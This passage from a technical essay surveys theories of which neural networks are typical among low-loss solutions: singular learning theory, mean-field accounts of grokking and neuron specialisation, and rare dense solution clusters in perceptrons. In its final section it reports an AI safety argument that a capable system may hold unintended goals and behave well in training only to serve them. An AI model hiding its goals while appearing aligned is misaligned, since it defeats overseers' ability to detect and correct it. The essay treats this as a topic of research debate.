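The posterior begins to favor B near n = 19,800. The penalty for inaccuracy grows linearly with n, while the penalty for complexity grows only logarithmically, so more data can move the posterior to a more complex mechanism if it is more accurate. As n grows, the posterior stays almost entirely on A, then moves almost entirely to B within about a thousand examples. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

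The exact position of the jump depends on the terms the table leaves out. If the constant favoured A by 50 units, B would take over near 25,300 instead. Researchers disagree about whether such terms far outweigh λ log n in networks with millions of parameters.

The learning coefficient also predicts generalisation. At temperature 1, the expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy from adding that example, and λ log n rises by about λ/n. A Bayesian who averages predictions over a whole region therefore has an expected excess error of about λ/n, plus the excess loss of the region's best setting. This is 0.01 + 10/n for A and 30/n for B, so B generalises better above n = 2,000. But the posterior favours A until n = 19,800, so between these two sizes the typical network is not the one that generalises best. Watanabe notes that, in general, the region with the lowest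 free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

### How much the reference measure matters

In the earlier example with binary weights, a slight change to the reference measure reversed the ranking of two structures. The learning coefficient is much more stable. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, although the volume does not. Changing the density of the reference measure also leaves λ the same, as long as the density stays smooth and positive near the solution. Only the constant changes, so with enough data two such measures give the same typical solutions.

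Degenerate solutions may not dominate if the measure vanishes at the singularities. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians sometimes use, is such a measure. It gives more weight to regions where a small change in the parameters makes a large difference to the predictions, and no weight to points where some changes make no difference. Watanabe reports that λ is then at least d/2, so degenerate solutions lose their advantage. This does not happen with a Gaussian or uniform initialisation distribution, but it shows that the dominance of degenerate solutions depends on the choice of measure.

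### Programs as points in a landscape

Idle and split neurons are very simple mechanisms. The larger claim, that λ reflects the organisation of a whole algorithm, is hard to test in a neural network because researchers have no agreed list of the algorithms a network might contain. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) instead study Turing machines, where the algorithm is written down.

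A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. A table of rules fixes what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next for each combination of symbol and state. These tables are discrete, so there is no volume around a program to measure. Murfet and Troiani make the space of programs continuous by replacing each table entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine, which can run any program in the family from its written code, draws a fresh sample each time it needs an entry. An ordinary program is then a point in a smooth parameter space, and nearby points represent the same program with small chances of misreading each entry.

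The loss measures how well a noisy program predicts the right answers. Two exact programs for the same task have equal loss, so at large n the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower λ, which depends on how misreadings affect the answers. For each possible error, Murfet and Troiani count the ways a single misreading changes the answer to each input, and they prove that these counts determine how the loss curves around the program. If an error never changes an answer by itself, the loss is flat in that direction to second order. If the effects of different errors are linearly dependent, some combination of changes can cancel, and the loss is flat to second order in that direction too.

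Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine has six rules, and each rule can go wrong in five ways, which gives 30 dimensions. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. In 24 of the 30 directions, a single error never changed an answer. Once the machine has found an A, for example, it doesn't matter what it writes on the tape. Two more flat directions came from combinations of errors, so the loss curved in only four. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it has found an A, and an error there immediately produces a wrong answer.

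Error correction gives the clearest link to λ. Suppose a program still gets every answer right after any C misreadings. If each misreading has a small probability w, the chance of a wrong answer is at most of order w^(C+1). The loss in this model behaves like the square of that chance, so it rises no faster than w^(2(C+1)). By the rule for powers, each of the d directions then contributes at most 1/(2(C+1)), which gives

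λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

Tolerating one error halves the usual upper bound on λ, from d/2 to d/4. For the 24 harmless directions in the example, λ is at most 6 instead of 12. This bound holds only if errors are confined to those directions. It does not extend to the full space, because a misreading in the last step can change the answer with no time left to correct it.

If this pattern is general, a longer program with built-in checks could have more volume than a compact program in which every entry is critical, so the typical program need not be the shortest. But the extra rules also create new places for errors, and Murfet and Troiani leave open when the benefit of the checks outweighs this drawback.

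Other kinds of organisation affect the shape of the landscape without necessarily lowering λ. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules, an error in one set of rules never affects the other group. The entries in the matrix of second derivatives that pair one set of rules with the other are then zero. Murfet and Troiani treat this block of zeros as the geometric signature of branching.

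These results do not make λ an intrinsic property of an algorithm. Murfet and Troiani point out that a universal machine could recognise part of a program and look up the answer in a stored table, in which case the structure of that part would have no effect on the geometry. They also compared the curvature of a second machine for the same task with that of the first, but only in one direction, where the two matched. Their examples show that a program's organisation affects the geometry, but they do not include two programs for the same task whose full learning coefficients are known to differ.

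### Theorems and conjectures

The volume law is a theorem for bounded parameter regions and real analytic losses, meaning losses that a power series describes near every point. Losses built from tanh neurons can meet this condition, but ReLU has a kink at zero and so is not analytic there. Hoogland dismisses this problem as unimportant, and Kurumadani notes that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has obtained the learning coefficient for ReLU activations.

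The free energy formula also requires a condition called relatively finite variance, which implies that all the best settings make the same predictions. Without it, two solutions could have the same average loss but make different mistakes. Their total losses on a random training set of n examples would then typically differ by an amount of order √n, which for large n is far larger than any multiple of log n. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that the condition holds whenever the model can represent the truth exactly, as in teacher-student experiments. It generally fails when the model is singular and cannot represent the truth. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data.

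Even where the formula holds, ranking mechanisms requires knowing their coefficients. Mathematicians know exact values for deep linear networks and some shallow nonlinear ones, but Kurumadani describes general formulas as largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer. Proving that one mechanism dominates another requires an upper bound on the first mechanism's coefficient and a lower bound on the second's, so upper bounds alone are not enough.

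The claim that λ tracks the algorithms inside deep networks is therefore a conjecture. Murfet and Troiani present the extension from Turing machines to neural networks as a hypothesis, which they call structural Bayesianism. Under this hypothesis, the posterior can favour some internal structures over others that predict equally well.

Applying the theory to ordinary training is also conjectural. The theorems describe how a posterior changes as examples accumulate, not how gradient descent changes a single network over time. Murfet told AXRP that extending them to gradient descent is not rigorously justified, and Hoogland calls this the biggest source of doubt about the theory. Murfet also said it was unclear whether the predicted phase transitions matter in very large models.

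## The view that structure comes from many neurons acting together

Singular learning theory studies a fixed network as the number of examples grows. Physicists more often let the width of the network and the number of examples grow together, and researchers disagree about whether the two approaches conflict. In the physicists' limit, a network with thousands of neurons is easier to describe than one with ten, because the differences between individual neurons average out. The network can then be described by a distribution over the weights of a neuron, which theorists can calculate for some simple networks.

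### One distribution for all the neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the average contribution of its N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

The reference measure draws each neuron's weights independently. The training data make the neurons depend on one another, but only through the output f, since the loss depends on nothing else. When N is large, f averages so many contributions that it barely differs from one posterior sample to the next. Each neuron therefore faces an almost fixed error on every training example, and its weights follow the distribution

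p(a, w) ∝ μ(a, w) · exp(a Σ_j t_j σ(w·x_j))

Here μ is the reference measure for a single neuron, and t_j is the network's remaining error on example j divided by the temperature. The exponential favours neurons that reduce the remaining errors. These errors depend on f, which is the average of aσ(w·x) over this distribution, so theorists have to solve for the errors and the distribution together. This is mean-field theory, in which every neuron responds to the average effect of all the others. If the distribution has one peak, the neurons are random variations on a single type, whereas several peaks mean that the network contains groups of neurons with different roles.

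Whether a new peak forms depends on a trade between entropy and fit. Suppose that the labels depend on one direction in a space of d inputs, and let Q be the overlap between this direction and a neuron's weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Only about (1 − Q²)^(d/2) of all directions have an overlap of Q or more, which gives the entropy cost of alignment. Suppose also that alignment improves the fit by gdQ³, where g grows with the amount of data. The free energy is then

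F(Q) = (d/2) ln(1/(1 − Q²)) − gdQ³

When the overlap Q is small, the penalty is proportional to Q² and outweighs the gain for any g, so Q = 0 is always a local minimum. With enough data, a second minimum appears at a larger Q, and it becomes the lower of the two when g passes about 0.98. The typical overlap then jumps from 0 to about 0.73. This jump is a first-order phase transition, and Q is its order parameter.

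The typical solution can still be hard to find. With g = 1.2 and d = 1,000, aligned weights are about 10⁴⁵ times as probable as unaligned ones. But a sampler that starts with no overlap and changes the weights gradually has to pass through overlaps near 0.31, which are about 2.6 million times less probable than its starting point. With d = 2,000, those overlaps are about 7 trillion times less probable.

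### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, applied this kind of theory to grokking, the sudden generalisation that Power and colleagues had reported a year earlier. In their first model, the correct output is the projection of the input onto a single direction w*, plus a small cubic correction in that projection. The student network has one hidden layer and trains with weight decay and added noise until it samples from the posterior. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and w*.

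The behaviour depends on a single combination of the settings:

u = n²A / (s⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, s² is the noise variance, and A/N is the prior variance of each outgoing weight. Doubling the data quadruples u, while doubling the width halves it. For a cubic correction of strength −0.3, the neurons scatter around zero overlap until u reaches about 30.2. Two new minima then appear at overlaps of about +1 and −1, each as deep as the old one.

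Just above the critical value, only some neurons move to the new minima. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour. Droplets form when the pressure is high enough, but each droplet lowers the pressure, so the rest stays vapour for a while. Similarly, aligned neurons reduce the error that favours alignment. With still more data, all the neurons align. The team found the same three phases in a second model, which learns modular addition, and calculated where its transition occurs.

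In this account, grokking is a change in the typical network as the data, noise or width changes, whereas the original experiments showed a delay during training. The theory replaces sums over the training set with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. It can therefore explain why new features appear abruptly, but not why a network may fit its training data long before it generalises. Separate experiments on finite datasets showed both the predicted features and a gap between training and test performance.

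Later work applied similar methods to tasks with several classes and to teacher networks with many neurons, where a typical network has more ways to divide the task among its neurons.

### Three ways to code the same classes

Networks can represent the same inputs as similar but spread that representation differently across their neurons. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, calculated which arrangement is typical for wide networks that classify inputs. They used a Gaussian prior and a temperature close to zero, so among the networks that fit the training data, the prior alone determines which are typical.

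Van Meegen and Sompolinsky divide the summed contributions of the last hidden layer by N, as in the formula for f above, whereas many theories divide by √N. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each contribute +1 or −1 at random, so that the total is typically about 100 in size. Dividing by √N gives an output of about 1, which is already a useful size, so a tiny adjustment to each neuron is enough to fit the labels. Theorists call such networks lazy. Dividing by N gives only 0.01, and the output can reach 1 only if the contributions mostly agree. Very large outgoing weights would remove this constraint, so they shrink the prior variance of these weights as the training set grows.

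Researchers often compare hidden layers by their kernel. For any two inputs, the kernel multiplies each neuron's activity on one by its activity on the other and averages over the neurons. It shows which inputs a layer treats as similar, but not which neurons are responsible. For example, here are three ways for ten neurons to represent two classes, A and B:

| Coding scheme | Activity of the neurons |
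|---|---|
| Analog | Every neuron responds to both classes, in its own proportions. The first responds with 0.98 to A and 0.17 to B, the second with 0.69 and 0.72, and so on at equal steps around a circle. |
| Redundant | Five neurons respond with 1 to A and 0 to B. The other five do the reverse. |
| Sparse | One neuron responds with 2.24 to A only and another with 2.24 to B only. The other eight respond to neither. |

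In all three cases, the kernel is 0.5 for two inputs from the same class and 0 for inputs from different classes.

van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that the neurons' nonlinearity determines which scheme is typical. In linear networks it is analog coding. The outgoing weights follow a Gaussian distribution, and each neuron's weights keep changing as the sampler runs.

Networks of sigmoidal neurons, whose activity rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, use redundant coding. In one test, a network with 500 neurons learned 500 unrelated inputs, with half of them in the first class and a quarter in each of the other two. A neuron with the code 1-1-0 responds to the first two classes but not the third. Large groups of neurons had the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, and a small group had 1-1-1. Each neuron kept its code throughout sampling. Swapping neurons between groups gives an equally typical network,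 but the networks in between are too improbable for the sampler to pass through.

ReLU networks use sparse coding. On the same task, three neurons each responded strongly to one class, and the other 497 carried little information about the classes. A single ReLU neuron can contribute so much to the output because its activity has no upper limit. If its activity and its outgoing weight are both of order √N, their product is of order N, which cancels the division by N. A sigmoidal neuron's activity never exceeds 1, so it would need an outgoing weight of order N, which the Gaussian prior makes far too improbable.

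The numbers used to encode the labels can change the typical structure, even when the correct class of every input stays the same. In the sigmoidal test, the target output was 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for each of the others. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky used 0.1 for the other classes, six codes appeared, the three that respond to a single class and the three that respond to two. As they raised the 0.1 to 0.5, the single-class codes disappeared and the 1-1-1 code appeared.

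The predicted coding schemes also appeared with real images. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, using 100 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. All three kinds of network showed the expected coding on the training images and largely kept it on test images. For CIFAR-10, they reported results only for sigmoidal networks. With 100 photographs from three classes, these networks showed redundant coding on the training images but not on test images, where the error was high. With all ten classes, 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, accuracy rose to 45% and the codes generalized to test images to varying degrees.

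These structures did little to improve generalisation. In the MNIST tests, the networks beat a Gaussian process with random features, mainly because their predictions varied less from one sample to another. Their average prediction was hardly better than the Gaussian process's, and in linear networks the two were identical. A shared internal structure can therefore be typical without being the reason that a network generalises.

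### When typical networks share neurons

Two 2025 papers by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues examine a harder case, in which the teacher has as many neurons as the student. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* studies networks with one hidden layer, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* extends the theory to deeper networks. The width is a fixed fraction of the number of inputs d, usually half, and the number of examples is αd². One hidden layer of width d/2 has d²/2 incoming weights, so α = 0.5 means one example per incoming weight.

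The teacher's weights are drawn from the student's reference measure, so the teacher is a typical network, statistically indistinguishable from a posterior sample. The overlap between student and teacher neurons therefore equals the overlap between the neurons of two independently sampled students, once the students' neurons are put in matching order. This overlap shows whether typical networks share an internal structure.

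The theory splits the teacher's function into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. With 100 inputs, the first three parts have 100, 5,050 and 171,700 coefficients. With 20,000 examples (α = 2), the student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and much of the quadratic part, but it has far too little data to learn the cubic coefficients one by one. It can get them right only by finding the teacher's neurons. If the teacher has 50 neurons, they have 5,000 incoming weights, and all the coefficients follow from these weights.

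Below a critical value of α, the typical student matches only a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and its neurons have no overlap with the teacher's. Above this value, individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. This change is called the specialisation transition. For tanh neurons, whose expansion has no quadratic part, the typical student learns only the linear part at first. Its error stays flat as data accumulate, then drops suddenly at the transition.

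Entropy delays the transition. If all the teacher's outgoing weights are equal, rotating the neurons' weight vectors into mixtures of one another leaves the quadratic part unchanged. For 50 neurons, these rotations form a space of 1,225 dimensions. This number grows like d², as fast as the amount of data, so the entropy of the rotations remains comparable in size to the effect of the fit. Reordering the neurons adds only ln 50! ≈ 148 units of entropy, which grows much more slowly than d².

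The same argument shows how the reference measure can determine whether typical networks share neurons. If every neuron squares its input, the function has no cubic or higher part to break the rotational symmetry. A student with Gaussian weights then never specialises, however much data it has, but one with ±1 weights can, because most rotations would give its weights other values. Below the transition, however, Barbier and colleagues found the same performance for Gaussian and ±1 weights.

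### How much data specialisation takes

The critical amount of data depends on the activation, the noise and the teacher's outgoing weights. Teacher neurons with large outgoing weights affect the labels most, so the student learns them first. In one test with tanh neurons, the outgoing weights were ±1.34 and ±0.45. The student's neurons aligned first with the teacher neurons with the larger weights, then with the rest at α ≈ 5, or about ten examples per weight. Almost all the neurons specialise together when the outgoing weights are equal, but specialisation spreads gradually from the strongest neurons to the weaker ones when the weights come from a continuous distribution.

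In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer starts to specialise before the second. With Gaussian outgoing weights and layers half as wide as the input, the second layer starts to align near α = 2.8, which is a little under four examples per weight. Barbier and colleagues also found that deeper teachers need more data per layer.

These thresholds describe the posterior, but a practical method may not reach the solution that dominates it. The team ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior by moving through weight space like a rolling ball. When it started from the teacher's weights, it stayed in the specialised solution. When the outgoing weights took only a few values and it started from random weights, it quickly matched the error of the unspecialised solution and then stalled. This is the same kind of trap as in the example with overlap Q, and the time needed to escape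 grew exponentially with d. For ±1 weights, a different sampler found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher.

Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, stalled in a similar way. With ReLU neurons and equal outgoing weights in the teacher, its error levelled off at the value expected of a single random sample from the unspecialised solutions. Adam therefore behaved somewhat like a posterior sampler, but it sampled from the unspecialised solutions after they had stopped dominating the posterior. The trained network resembled networks that are typical when there is less data.

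The tests showed no clear barrier when the outgoing weights came from a continuous distribution, but the team regards the evidence as inconclusive. In networks with two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stalled with the first layer specialised but not the second, and Adam did not get that far.

### What the calculations assume

Barbier and colleagues used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics that finds an average log-volume by considering several copies of the network trained on the same data. They also assumed that the outputs of different posterior samples jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, which their simulations supported. Their results can be compared with a rigorous solution for neurons that square their inputs and have Gaussian weights. In narrow networks, their equations wrongly predicted specialisation, and they suspect that numerical error may have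 caused this. The free energy was within about 1% of the correct value, but even an error that small can make the wrong solution look typical. In the later paper, they conjecture that the theory is exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part.

The inputs in these models are mostly Gaussian noise, and a random "teacher" network produces the labels. One experiment instead used MNIST images, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels, as the inputs, and the theory matched the simulations well except when there were few examples. The teacher was still random, so the experiment tests whether the theory can handle realistic inputs but gives little evidence about realistic tasks. The theory also becomes unwieldy as depth increases. For three or more hidden layers, it covers only activations with no linear or quadratic part, which excludes ReLU and ordinary tanh.

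The coding schemes depend even more on the choice of scaling. Dividing the output by √N instead of N, with width and data still growing together, shrinks the part of the kernel that reflects learning by a factor of about N and leaves the typical hidden layer close to random. The prior that serves as the reference measure also has to change with the size of the training set, which is uncommon in practice. van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that training without noise also produced sparse and redundant coding under this prior. They suggest that nobody had reported these schemes before because standard training doesn't adjust the prior in this way.

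## The view that training finds rare networks

The views so far describe most low-loss networks, but those descriptions may not apply to trained networks if training ends in a tiny, unusual part of the low-loss set. In one simple model, no fast algorithm seems able to reach the typical solutions, and the algorithms that succeed find rare ones instead. In another, a random low-loss network generalises no better than chance, while one trained by gradient descent generalises well.

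### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is the version of Gardner's model in which each of the N weights is +1 or −1. The training set has P patterns, each a list of N random values of ±1 with a random label. The number of patterns per weight is α = P/N. A solution is a choice of weights for which the weighted sum of every pattern has the same sign as its label. Solutions exist up to the capacity, α ≈ 0.83.

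In 2014 Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima calculated that almost all of these solutions are isolated, however few patterns there are per weight. To get from a typical solution to the nearest other one, you have to flip a fraction of the weights that doesn't depend on N. Malatesta shows that this fraction reaches about 22% at capacity.

A rough calculation with 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns explains why. Each pattern's weighted sum, multiplied by its label, is positive when the answer is correct. In a typical solution, these products are spread roughly like the positive half of a bell curve with a width of √10,000 = 100. Flipping ten weights changes each product by about 2√10 ≈ 6 in a random direction. About 250 products are smaller than that, and each could easily change sign. The chance that all 5,000 answers stay correct is about 10⁻⁵². There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten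 weights, so the expected number of solutions ten flips away is about 10⁻¹⁹.

A solution that keeps every sum well away from zero is surrounded by other solutions. Its margin κ is the smallest of the sums divided by √N. At α = 0.5 the largest possible margin is about 0.418, so in this example a solution with that margin has sums of at least about 41.8. Each flip changes a sum by 2, so 20 flips change it by at most 40 and cannot produce an error. All 4 × 10⁶¹ settings exactly 20 flips away are therefore solutions too.

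### What surrounds a solution

Local entropy measures how many other solutions lie near a given one. In the binary perceptron, it is the logarithm of the number of solutions that differ from the given one in a fraction d of the weights, divided by the total number of weights. It can't exceed −d ln d − (1−d) ln(1−d), the value it takes if every setting of the weights at that distance is a solution. The Franz-Parisi method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, draws a reference solution from a chosen distribution and averages its local entropy over many draws and datasets. A negative average means there are no solutions at that distance.

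In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) sampled reference solutions evenly from all those with at least a given margin. With no margin requirement, the curve is negative at small distances, which confirms that typical solutions are isolated. With any positive margin, almost every weight setting close to the reference is a solution. At α = 0.5, a margin below about 0.03 gives a small ball dense with solutions, surrounded by a shell that has none. Between 0.03 and 0.04, the shell contains some solutions, but fewer than closer in. Above 0.04, the number of solutions rises steadily out to large distances.

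High-margin solutions are isolated from others with the same margin. But they lie closer together than low-margin solutions do, and solutions with smaller margins fill the space between them. The neighbourhoods of high-margin solutions overlap to form the dense regions. These regions contain exponentially many solutions but only a vanishing share of the total, because the number of solutions falls exponentially as the required margin rises.

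Algorithms still find these dense regions. Baldassi, Lauditi and their co-authors tested focusing belief propagation, an algorithm designed to seek out dense regions by passing messages between weights and patterns. With 2,001 weights, it reached solutions with slightly higher local entropy than the maximum-margin ones. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) report in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* that simpler algorithms not designed for this purpose usually reach dense clusters too. When a teacher network provides the labels, the dense solutions also generalise better than typical ones. The typical solution therefore does not correctly predict either the density of solutions around a trained perceptron or its test error.

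Most of these results depend on the non-rigorous replica method, but mathematicians have proved that typical solutions are isolated in the symmetric binary perceptron. This model is closely related to the ordinary binary perceptron, but each weighted sum must stay within a band around zero. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved that the symmetric model has clusters as wide as the whole space when α is small enough, and clusters whose width is proportional to N at every α below capacity (summarised in Stojnic, 2025, *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*). These results extend to the ordinary binary perceptron under some technical assumptions.

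### Where algorithms stop

As α increases, the dense regions shrink and break up. Several thresholds lie close together:

| Patterns per weight (α) | What happens in the binary perceptron |
|---|---|
| 0.729 | Local entropy around typical maximum-margin solutions stops rising steadily with distance |
| 0.748 | An empty shell appears around those solutions |
| 0.75–0.77 | The best known algorithms stop finding solutions |
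| 0.77–0.78 | Local entropy around the densest regions breaks down |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out |

The change at 0.729 is the local-entropy transition. Below it, a maximum-margin solution belongs to a region that extends across large distances, while above it the region has a limited size, which suggests that one large cluster has broken into pieces. The value 0.748 marks an overlap gap, so two solutions can be close together or far apart but never at certain distances in between. Mathematicians have shown that an overlap gap prevents several classes of algorithm from finding solutions, including those whose output changes only slightly when the data do.

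Neither value is an exact limit for algorithms, since some succeed beyond both. Both values refer to typical maximum-margin solutions, and slightly denser solutions exist. Looking directly for the densest regions puts the local-entropy transition at about 0.77, and Stojnic's separate method gives a value between 0.77 and 0.78. Stojnic's later paper *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) estimates the algorithmic limit at 0.7764 without using local entropy.

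Despite this agreement, nobody has proved that the break-up of the clusters causes the algorithms to fail. The two transitions are so close that experiments can hardly separate their effects. Stojnic also points to a shortest-path problem that has an overlap gap but is easy to solve, so a gap does not make every problem hard.

### Continuous weights

Typical solutions are easier to find when the weights are continuous. In the spherical perceptron, the weights can take any values whose squares add up to N. If the required margin κ is zero, each pattern allows half of the sphere, and the overlap of these halves is a single convex region. A negative κ tolerates small errors, so each pattern excludes a cap smaller than half the sphere, and the remaining solutions surround these caps. This model, the negative spherical perceptron, is a simple example of a non-convex landscape with continuous weights.

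Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions of the negative-margin perceptron with continuous weights are never completely isolated. Solutions with wider margins still have higher local entropy, but whether training finds them depends on the method. With a margin of κ = −0.5 and one training example per weight (α = 1), simulated annealing, which makes random changes while slowly lowering a temperature, reached solutions with about the same local entropy as typical ones. Focusing belief propagation reached the rare regions where solutions are dense.

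The local-entropy transition also has a different meaning here. At κ = −0.5 it occurs at α ≈ 4.2, but algorithms still find solutions beyond it, apparently all the way to capacity. Below the transition, the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions found by SGD is almost free of errors, but near 4.2 a barrier appears along this path. The estimate of the transition becomes less reliable for more negative margins, where the simplest form of the replica method breaks down.

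Malatesta describes the set of solutions at low α as a star. Typical solutions are at the tips, and the shortest path between two of them passes through settings that make errors. Solutions with a large enough margin are at the centre, and the shortest path from them to any other solution is free of errors. Rare solutions can therefore be central in the landscape even when algorithms can reach the typical ones.

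### The loss and the activation

The calculations for the binary perceptron treat all solutions as equally good, but training usually minimises a loss that distinguishes between them. For a classifier this is normally the cross-entropy, which for one pattern can be written as

ℓ(x) = (1/2γ) ln(1 + e^(−2γx))

where x is the pattern's weighted sum, multiplied by its label and divided by √N, and γ controls how sharply the loss falls. At γ = 1, a barely correct answer with x = 0.1 costs 0.30 and a comfortable one with x = 1 costs 0.06. Counting errors gives both a loss of zero.

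Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, applied the Franz-Parisi method to typical minima of the cross-entropy in the binary perceptron. At α = 0.4, these minima lie in dense clusters when γ is 1 or 2. As γ goes to infinity, the loss no longer rewards a margin and the minima become isolated again. At α = 0.6, the minima are isolated when γ is 1 but lie in dense clusters when γ is 3.

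This weakens the case against studying typical networks. The same weight settings are exponentially rare among those with no training errors but typical among those with the lowest cross-entropy. A posterior built from the cross-entropy would predict them correctly at low temperature. At least in this model, much of the apparent conflict between typical and trained networks arises because the networks are counted by their training errors but trained on cross-entropy.

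The architecture also matters. Malatesta reports that ReLU activations and weight regularisation both widen the flat regions. Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina compared two networks with the same hidden layer of ±1 neurons. The committee machine takes a majority vote of the neurons' outputs and has wide flat regions. The parity machine multiplies the outputs together, so changing any one reverses the answer. It has no wide flat regions. Even in its densest parts, and at any distance, only about one weight setting in 2^P fits all P patterns, the same share as if every label were an independent coin flip.

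Different training methods also reach regions of different widths. In committee machines with nine hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 random patterns, a greedy rule that makes the easiest correction to each error found the narrowest solutions. The same rule found much wider solutions when 20 copies of the network were trained at once, each pulled towards their average. SGD found solutions of intermediate width, which were wider when the scale of the weights grew slowly.

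### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Perceptrons trained on random labels have no rule to generalise to. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied a problem that does have a hidden rule. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. The rows of a low-rank matrix are all combinations of a few basic rows, and each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 2 and 4 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second. The missing entry must be 6 if the matrix has rank one, but it could be any number if the rank is unrestricted.

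The learner represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₁, possibly with an activation function between them. The hidden width k is large enough for W to have any rank. Test error is the error on measurements orthogonal to the training ones, so only a preference for certain matrices can help the learner.

The width theorem keeps the depth fixed and lets the width k grow. It assumes an antisymmetric activation, such as tanh or the identity, and independent random weights from a symmetric distribution with the usual scaling for width. As k grows, the probability that a network generalises, given that it fits the training data, approaches the probability for a random network chosen without using the data, so Guess and Check becomes no better than chance. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

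The proof uses the central limit theorem. Each entry of W is a sum of contributions from many hidden neurons, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. For such a matrix, orthogonal measurements are statistically independent. Fitting the training measurements therefore gives no information about the others, just as knowing the three entries above would not help predict the fourth if all four were drawn separately.

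Gradient descent does not have this problem. Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for two-layer networks with no activation function, which guarantees low test error with probability approaching one as the width grows. The theorem requires the measurements to satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so two different low-rank matrices can't produce the same measurements.

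However, the comparison uses different weight distributions for gradient descent and random sampling. The guarantee for gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights to shrink with width k roughly as k^(−13.5) or faster, on top of the usual scaling, while the width theorem keeps this variance fixed. At width 100, the required shrinkage is a factor of 10⁻²⁷, and random draws that small would practically never fit the measurements. Gradient descent's advantage may therefore come partly from where it starts, and the result does not show that it beats random sampling from its own initial distribution.

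By contrast, the depth theorem shows that if the width is fixed and the depth d grows, the chance that Guess and Check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d. The theorem assumes no activation function, a true matrix of rank one and norm one, measurements with the restricted isometry property, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product also has norm one.

In this case the proof uses the fact that a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each layer shrank the second-strongest direction by 20% relative to the strongest, 50 layers would shrink it by a factor of about 70,000. A random deep network therefore has the right kind of structure even without any data. If it also fits the measurements, the restricted isometry property forces it to be close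 to the true matrix.

Small experiments are consistent with both theorems. Alexander and colleagues used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, which leaves ten directions untested. Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh networks. Gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. The theorems don't cover leaky ReLU.

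The width theorem also fixes the tolerance for training error before the width grows. It leaves open whether, at any given width, a strict enough tolerance would make Guess and Check generalize. Holding the width fixed while the tolerance shrinks is closer to the limit that singular learning theory studies. A result in the paper's appendix removes the fixed tolerance, but only under much stronger assumptions. Experiments that directly compare random sampling with gradient descent on ordinary neural networks have given conflicting results.

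### Does this apply to structured data?

An obvious objection is that networks with one or two layers, trained on random patterns, may be a poor guide to networks trained on real data. When labels are random, the weights must fit each pattern separately, whereas a simple rule can fit many related examples at once. Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina chose random patterns partly because the mathematics is manageable and partly to find features of the landscape that do not depend on correlations in the data.

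They also ran a small test on real images, training committee machines with nine hidden neurons to tell dresses from coats in 500 Fashion-MNIST images. They ran each method 50 times, and wider solutions tended to have lower test error. They then shuffled each pixel's values among the images, which destroyed the correlations between pixels. The solutions looked much the same, but the flat regions were slightly smaller, so the correlations in the original data had, if anything, enlarged them.

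But the experiment compared trained networks only with one another, not with a random sample of the low-loss networks for the same images, so it doesn't show whether the trained ones were rare. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes growing evidence that rare dense clusters matter well beyond the binary perceptron. The evidence that typical solutions are isolated applies to far fewer models, because the result depends on discrete weights and doesn't hold even in the spherical perceptron. Baldassi, Malatesta and their co-authors expect discrete and continuous models to become more alike in deep networks, but say this needs more analysis.

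## Counting arguments about modularity and hidden goals

The perceptron and matrix results come from models simple enough to analyse mathematically. AI safety researchers often argue more informally, by judging which kind of internal organisation allows the most working networks. Some conclude that networks will contain parts with simple interfaces. Others conclude that a capable AI system will probably have goals its developers never intended, and will behave well in training only because that serves those goals.

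### Counting on both sides of an interface

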